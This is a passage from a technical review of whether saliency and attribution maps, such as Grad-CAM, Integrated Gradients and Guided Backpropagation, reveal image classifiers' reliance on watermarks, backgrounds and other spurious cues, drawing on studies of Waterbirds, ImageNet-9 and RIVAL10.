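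Attribution to the watermark was highest for the networks trained without watermarks, and some of this may be correct. Their AUROC fell from 89.8% on clean images to 87.1% when half of each class had the watermark, and to 84.7% when mostly dogs had it. The watermark evidently affected their output and probably pushed it towards "cat", because the score fell further when the watermark was mainly on dogs. An unfamiliar feature can therefore receive more attribution because it changes the network's output, as well as because it misleads the attribution method.

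### Reversing the colours

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that zero stood for white instead of black. The new networks performed about as well as the originals, and the edge filter's output was unchanged. The watermark still raised attribution with deconvolution and LRP-αβ. But it now lowered attribution with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε for all three kinds of network, and with Integrated Gradients for two of them.

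The class-linked networks still relied on the watermark, so a change in encoding had reversed its apparent importance. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the baseline problem partly explains this reversal. An all-zero reference image is black under the first encoding and white under the second, so a pale watermark differs much more from the first reference than from the second.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used lightness as the cue, darkening half of 15,000 animal photographs and lightening half of 15,000 vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 96.8% when lightness was linked to class and 64.3% when it was not. For every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution on the lightness channel rose for lighter test images and fell for darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

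### How far the result applies to pasted objects

The study leaves out Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the two map methods that did best on BAM's comparisons between images. It also leaves out SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and TCAV. Three of the five methods it tests multiply by pixel values or do something similar, which may explain their sensitivity to brightness. All of the networks had the same simple design with three convolutional layers. The study is strong evidence against treating a highlight from the tested methods as a sign of reliance, but it doesn't show that every method fails in the same way.

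A translucent watermark, like a pasted object, has sharp edges and is foreign to the photograph. The two also differ in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The watermark always brightens what it covers, while a pasted dog may be darker than the scene. The watermark has thin strokes and lets some of the animal show through, while the dog is solid, has its own texture and completely hides the scene behind it. The watermark also looks the same every time, whereas BAM's dogs vary. The influence of edges probably carries over to pasted objects better than that of brightness.

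### False alarms and cues that are hard to see

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a text tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They counted a network as not relying on a cue only if adding the cue moved fewer than 10% of the tested images to any given class. They then compared the attribution maps with a mask that marked only the cue. In each cell below, the first number is the similarity for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for networks that didn't.

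| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag better when the network didn't use it than when it did. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attribution maps can indicate reliance where there is none. But the similarity measure is SSIM, and most of the mask is black, so a mostly black map can score well without highlighting the tag. The small differences within each cell are better evidence than the scores themselves, and they show that this measure, applied to these maps, barely separates networks that use the tag from networks that don't. By contrast,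 TCAV's scores did not indicate reliance on the tag in networks that didn't use it.

The blurred background had the opposite result. Networks relied on it, but their maps matched the blurred region poorly, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35. An appendix table seems to contradict this. It lists 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays under a differently named measure, so the size of the failure is uncertain. A poor match still makes sense, because blurring removes edges.

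A classifier may also rely on the absence of a cue, which a heat map of the test image alone cannot show directly. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an added patch and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch in those images because it wasn't there. The paper's method instead scores pixels in the training images by their influence on a prediction, and it gave the patch more importance as the network relied on it more.

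### Maps that a classifier can tell apart

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures had detected. They first tried those measures on artificial maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the cue's mask, almost as high as the 1.0 for ideal maps, which makes the measure hard to interpret. In the birds-and-dogs study, noise scored close to zero on SSIM, probably because the maps and masks were scaled differently.

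They instead trained a second classifier to read the maps. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on images of simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, then predicted from a single map whether a network it hadn't seen relied on the cue. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients on two image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The "unrelated images" had no cue and came from classes it had never marked.

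| Cue | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unrelated images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The noise maps scored 51.2%, as expected. The real maps clearly differed between the two kinds of network, even on images where a person could see no sign of the cue.

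This is compatible with the results of Clark and colleagues, who also found a consistent difference between class-linked and balanced networks, though it was small compared with the effect of the watermark's presence. A classifier trained on thousands of maps can use a faint difference spread over the whole image that a person looking at one map would miss.

The result is also of limited use for finding unknown cues, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was already known. Nor does it show that the maps put the cue in the right place. Unrelated images contained no cue to highlight, so the classifier must have recognised some other trace of the training. A high score is therefore possible even when the maps rank object and background wrongly. If the comparison networks had never been trained on images with the cue, the trace might reflect exposure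 to the cue rather than reliance on it. Using comparison networks trained with the cue equally often in every class would settle this.

### The dispute over Guided Backpropagation

The 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues made Guided Backpropagation the standard example of a method whose maps don't depend on the network's weights. When they randomised an ImageNet network's weights from the top layer down, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation's stayed the same throughout. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported the same insensitivity with a ResNet-50. It also reported that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's tend to look alike before and after randomisation because their resolution is low. In BAM, Guided Backpropagation's maps also barely changed as networks stopped using the dog.

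*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) could not confirm the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. Its maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 show fine texture, such as a dog's hair, that is missing from the maps for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover parts of an image and measure the effect on the output. They give two reasons why the randomisation test might be unfair. First, it favours noisy maps, because two noisy maps never look alike. Second, replacing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above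 can't either, so a correct map should leave the grass dark before and after the replacement. The second reason can't fully explain the 2018 result, because the maps still looked the same when every layer was random.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question the images instead. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and similar maps would be correct for both. They designed tasks in which the trained network should respond to something different.

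One task used images of digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Another task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs joined together, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph always came from a group of five classes and determined the label, while the other came from a group that had no effect on the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the published examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the network trained to identify it and the digit for the network trained on digits. For the ResNet-18, it highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. With a random network, it highlighted both photographs.

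These results show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether, because if it did, it would give the same map for the digit network and the shape network. But its response to the network may still often be too small to outweigh an object's prominence. The two photographs in a pair are the same size and similarly detailed, so a modest response may be enough to put them in the right order. A pasted dog is more prominent than the bamboo, so the same response may not be enough.

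Yona and Greenfeld also give a different kind of evidence. They show selected maps without scores, so it isn't clear how often the method gives more attribution to the photograph that matters. Someone could settle this by counting how often it does so across all the pairs and comparing the count with those for an edge filter and a random network.

### Controls for a composite test

A tester can check for prominence by running the same scoring procedure with a few substitutions:

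- An edge filter and the raw image, scored as if they were attribution maps. Both can do well on a test that uses one classifier. If an edge filter puts the object first in 80% of images, a method that does so in 82% has shown very little.
- An untrained network of the same design, with several sets of random weights. If its maps rank the regions as the trained network's do, training may have had little to do with the order. A difference isn't enough to pass a method, since noise also produces one. The untrained network's output may really depend on the object, so the tester should measure that as well.
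- A network trained without the link between the cue and the label. Ideally there are two, one that saw the cue equally often in every class and one that never saw it. The first shows how much attribution a familiar but uninformative cue gets, and the second shows the effect of novelty. BAM's scene classifier is of the first kind.
- Random masks of the same shape and size as the object. Yang and Kim used random masks for MCS and IDR, but these mostly fall on ordinary scenery and so don't control for prominence. A mask around a second pasted object that the network doesn't need would be a stricter comparison.

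The remaining control is to measure the size, brightness, contrast and edge strength of each region, then choose or adjust the objects until the regions are similar. Clark and colleagues also call for benchmarks whose informative features blend into the image. Softening the seam around a pasted object would help too. After such changes, the tester would need to measure reliance again, because the network may have been using the contrast or the seam.

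Exact matching is difficult with a dog and a forest, so it may be easier to paste two objects into every training image and train two networks, each of which needs a different object. Both objects are then equally familiar. In the example at the start, the method gives A more attribution than B in both networks, so it is right for one network and wrong for the other. If a method ranks the needed object first in both networks, image by image, the prominence of either object can't explain the result.

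## What attribution maps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds show

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds would suit a test of attribution methods, though neither was built for that purpose. Both have object masks, and researchers have trained networks on them that differ widely in how much they rely on the background. But researchers often use attribution maps on these datasets to illustrate a conclusion about the network instead.

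### Two images from ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues published maps of two images for two networks, one trained on original photographs and the other on objects with random backgrounds. As the researchers expected, the second network's maps highlighted more of the object.

Xiao and colleagues had already measured a large difference in how much the networks relied on the background, so there was a known answer to check the maps against. Measuring reliance first is the right order for a test, but two images are too few. If a method's highlight moved towards or away from the object at random, it would move towards the object in both images one time in four. Xiao and colleagues present the maps only as a qualitative observation and draw their conclusions about reliance from accuracy.

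### Grad-CAM pictures as evidence on Waterbirds

Researchers who propose a way to make networks rely less on the background often show attribution maps from an ordinary network beside those from their own network. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Attention IoU* that this qualitative use of maps is common in work on reducing bias.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025), a typical example, uses class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises. Its maps highlight the background for an ordinary Waterbirds network and the bird's body for the corrected one. The paper concludes that the correction leads networks to use more relevant patterns. Its accuracy results also support this, since the correction raised a small vision transformer's worst-group accuracy from 67.1% to 89.1%.

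*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps for Group DRO and a new training method, using only images that Group DRO misclassified and the new method classified correctly. Group DRO's maps often highlight a narrow part of the bird, and sometimes the background. The new method's maps extend to the wings, beak or feet. The paper takes this as confirmation that its method is less prone to misleading features, but a narrow highlight on a bird's torso is not a sign of reliance on the background. Some of the difference may also come from the choice of images. The two networks disagree about every one, so if each map explains its own network's prediction, one map explains "landbird" and the other "waterbird".

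The argument from these pictures is circular. The highlight's move to the bird shows that the network now relies on the bird only if highlights mark what the network relies on, and that is what a test of attribution has to establish. Improved worst-group accuracy can support the conclusion without the pictures, and the pictures could then serve as evidence that highlights mark what the network relies on. But they are evidence only if they could have turned out differently, which is doubtful when someone has picked the images by hand. If the highlight moved towards the bird by chance in half of the 5,794 test images, there would be about 2,900 suitable images for a figure that needs six.

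*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses accuracy as evidence instead. It compares versions of a ResNet-34 that were trained with Group DRO, fine-tuned to reduce bias, or edited by the paper's own method with ten cleaned samples. It concludes that the editing greatly reduces dependence on the background. This avoids the circular reasoning, but accuracy measures reliance only indirectly.

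Serianni and colleagues list three explanations for a network's errors on landbirds over water. The network may use the whole background, it may use one object in the background, such as a boat, or it may use only the bird but fail because the bird is in flight and looks small. Worst-group accuracy could be equally low in all three cases, so a reliable map would still help to tell them apart.

### Turning the pictures into a test

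The most important change would be to choose the images at random, before anyone sees the maps. Even six random images would be informative if the highlight moved towards the bird in all of them, since that would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. Testing a less consistent method takes more images. With about 200, a tester has an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that is right 60% of the time from one that is right half the time.

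The tester also has to measure the background's effect on each image, for instance by replacing water with land and recording how far the margin falls. The tester can then check whether the background gets more attribution on images where this effect is larger, and whether its attribution drops more between the two networks on images where the effect drops more. Running other attribution methods and an edge filter on the same images would show whether Grad-CAM tracks the effect better than they do.

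Eisenberg and colleagues tested a model on 1,000 Waterbirds images, showing it only the bird or only the background. They caution that they divided each image using segments the model itself had retained. A test of attribution maps should use the bird masks from CUB instead, so that errors in the model's segments don't affect the reference.

### Maps for a whole test set

Serianni and colleagues come much closer to such a test. They made several versions of the Waterbirds training set, with between 50% and 100% of the birds on their usual background, and trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on each. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the whole balanced test set and compared them with the bird masks. Their mask score is

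score = Σ(a × b) ÷ Σ((a + b) ÷ 2)²,

where a is the attribution at one position of the grid and b is the mask's value there, after scaling the map and the mask so that each adds up to 1. Identical pictures score 1 and pictures that don't overlap score 0.

As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the average Grad-CAM score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Ten EfficientNetV2-S networks at each level showed a very similar pattern. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM's average response changes in the right direction when networks rely more on the background.

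The mask score fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, so the figures don't support Serianni and colleagues' claim that the fall in the score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy. The level of the score is also hard to interpret. If the bird covers a share p of the image, a completely flat map scores 4p ÷ (3p + 1), which is 0.41 when p is 15% and 0.50 when p is 20%. The maps from the networks with the strongest link may therefore have matched the bird no better than a flat map would.

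Part of the trend may come from which class each map explains. The paper describes Grad-CAM as explaining the predicted class. As the link between background and label grows stronger, the networks misclassify more of the landbirds on water, so more of those images get a map for "waterbird". Computing every map for the same class, or for the margin between the two classes, would separate this effect from a change in the network.

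The study uses one attribution method and relies on worst-group accuracy instead of measuring the background's effect, so it can't show whether any single image's map is right. The relationship also did not hold on real photographs. Across 17 attributes of the celebrity faces in CelebA, Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation between mask score and worst-group accuracy. For example, the maps for "wearing lipstick" matched the mouth poorly, although worst-group accuracy was moderately high. The researchers suspect that the networks used other features associated with the person's sex. They also note that a map shows only location, so it can't distinguish two cues in the same place, such as hair colour and waviness.

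### Noise on objects and backgrounds in RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with their noise test on RIVAL10, a collection of natural photographs in ten classes, including birds, ships and dogs. They tested ResNets and vision transformers with several kinds of training, keeping each pretrained network fixed and fitting only a final linear layer to the ten classes. Every network classified more than 90% of the clean test images correctly.

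They drew Gaussian noise independently for every pixel, at seven levels with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 255-point brightness scale, and clipped the result to the valid range. With ten trials per level on about 5,000 test images, each network faced about 350,000 noisy versions of each region. They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) ÷ (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

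where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. A positive value means that noise on the object does more harm.

The denominator of RFS is the largest gap possible for a given average accuracy. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, so the gap could be at most 60 points (100% and 40%), and RFS is 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. A network that tolerates noise better and scores 96% and 90% has a gap of only 6 points out of a possible 14, but its RFS is higher, at 0.43. Dividing by the largest possible gap helps compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees, but it also magnifies small differences when both accuracies are near 100%.

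ResNets trained to resist small malicious changes to images had the lowest RFS, followed by a ResNet trained with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. But the average overlap between the Grad-CAM highlight and the object differed little between networks when only pixels above half the maximum were counted.

The two measures sometimes gave opposite results. DeiTs, vision transformers trained on less data with heavily altered images, had much lower RFS than standard vision transformers, but their maps matched the objects better. The attack-resistant ResNets' maps also matched the objects well, although these networks had the lowest RFS of all. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that maps alone may not fully show a network's sensitivity.

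### Should overlap and noise sensitivity agree?

There are two reasons to expect some disagreement. First, noise hides fine texture but hardly changes the average colour of a large area, so a network that recognises ships by the blue of the sea might stay accurate when the sea is noisy, and seem not to rely on it. Second, a network that ignores the sea in clean photographs might respond to the noise as if it were a texture it learned in training. Adding noise to a region therefore measures how easily that region can disrupt the network, which is related to reliance but not the same.

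Overlap penalises a correct map if the network uses only part of the object, such as a dog's nose, a problem it shares with the masks for simple shapes. Also, the transformers' RFS rose with the noise level, but Grad-CAM explains the clean image, so no single map could match all of their RFS values.

Another test in the same study makes it harder to attribute the low RFS scores to the noise itself. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the networks with the lowest RFS, the attack-resistant ResNets and the SimCLR network, lost the most accuracy. Grey backgrounds are also unfamiliar, but they disturb a network very differently from noise. Both edits therefore indicate that these networks depend unusually heavily on the background. Average overlap doesn't single them out, so it is evidently a poor way to rank networks by their reliance on context.

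The maps were more useful for finding suspicious cues, which can then be tested with edited images. Sorting the photographs by the difference between the object's and the background's average attribution turned up ships whose maps highlighted water and birds whose maps highlighted branches and feeders. The noise test supports these suspicions, since predictions for ships and birds were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object.

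### Background information that moves onto the bird

Grad-CAM usually uses a late layer and treats each position in it as representing the image patch at the same location. Wang and Lu's layer-by-layer replacements suggest that this can be wrong for backgrounds. In their Waterbirds pairs, the second image showed the same bird on the opposite type of background. For ImageNet-9, they paired the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of the same object.

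They compared the network's activity on the two images at a series of layers, 17 in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a vision transformer. Two measures summarise each layer:

- locality = difference in activity at the background's positions ÷ difference at all positions
- withdrawability = (s − s_layer) ÷ (s − s_image)

Here s is the score of the originally predicted class, s_image is that class's score for the image with the other background, and s_layer is its score when, in that layer only, activity from the other image replaces the original image's activity at the background's positions. Suppose changing the background lowers the score from 8 to 5. If replacing the activity in an early layer gives 5.3, withdrawability is 2.7 ÷ 3 = 0.9. If replacing it in a late layer gives 7.6, withdrawability is 0.13, because most of the background's effect no longer passes through the background's positions.

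Wang and Lu call it lock-in when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. They say locality has declined when it stays at or below half its starting value for two layers. The depths below run from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Images | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality declined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
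| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 0.67 | 76.9% |
| ImageNet-9 | Vision transformer | 87.1% | 0.63 | 80.3% |

The last column covers only pairs in which both changes occurred. In most of these pairs, the difference between the two images disappeared from the background positions before those positions stopped determining the score.

Correction also worked better before lock-in than after it. Wang and Lu trained a small module to rebuild the activity at the background's positions as if the background had changed. For the Waterbirds ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with the module at the best layer before lock-in and 86.7% with it at the best layer after. They chose these layers using the correct labels, so the figures show where the network can be corrected rather than how well a usable method would perform.

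The percentages cover only the pairs Wang and Lu kept, in which changing the background lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. Across Waterbirds and UrbanCars, about 51% of the otherwise acceptable pairs met this threshold. On ImageNet-9, their ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 76.2% of the original photographs correctly, about 20 points below Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50s, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

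Locality also declines more than even spreading would explain. If the background covers 80% of the positions and the difference spreads evenly, locality is still 0.8. For it to fall to 0.5, changing the water must alter the network's activity four times as much, on average, at the bird's positions as at the background's. This is surprising enough to need replication.

Some of the controls support the lock-in finding. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. In 2,312 pairs, two ways of choosing the new background gave similar orderings of lock-in depth (rank correlation 0.79). The control that replaced random positions is less helpful here because it needs an equally large area outside the background, which doesn't exist when the background covers more than half of the image.

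### What this implies for maps from a late layer

Wang and Lu say that a map may keep highlighting a cue after the cue's location no longer controls the prediction. Their experiments measure activity and predictions rather than the accuracy of maps, so the consequences for Grad-CAM are inferred.

The inference is easiest to follow in a ResNet-50, which averages the positions of its last convolutional layer and applies a linear classifier. The class score is therefore a sum of one contribution from each position, plus a constant. Grad-CAM's map for that layer consists of these same contributions with the negative ones set to zero. In this invented example, all the contributions are positive and the constant is zero:

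| Background | From the bird's positions | From the background's positions | "Waterbird" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Land | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Change | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 |

Replacing water with land halves the score, so the network relies heavily on the background. But only 0.4 points of the 3-point change come through the background's positions, which gives a withdrawability of 0.13. For the image with water, Grad-CAM would give the bird five sixths of the attribution. Researchers publish maps that look like this as evidence that a network has learned to use the bird.

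A new training method could in principle produce the usual before-and-after maps, in which attribution moves from the background to the bird, just by changing where the network combines information about the two. The classifier would still rely on the background as much as before. Attribution maps can also make the background look more important than it is, because information about the bird can reach the background's positions.

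Maps from late layers can sometimes show reliance on the background. In Serianni and colleagues' networks, the highlight moved off the bird as the link to the background grew stronger. Wang and Lu's definition of lock-in also requires only three consecutive layers, so withdrawability could recover before the layer that Grad-CAM uses. The tester would have to measure withdrawability at that layer.

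Methods that trace the score back to the pixels, such as Integrated Gradients, avoid this problem because they can attribute the water's effect to the water even when it affects the score through the bird's positions. This doesn't make them more accurate overall, since they have other faults, including their dependence on the baseline.

Wang and Lu's image pairs could be used to test this inference directly. One could compute Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, the latter at both the last layer and a layer before lock-in, then compare the background's attribution in each map with the measured fall in the score. If the inference is right, the last-layer Grad-CAM maps should understate the background most in the pairs with the lowest withdrawability at that layer.
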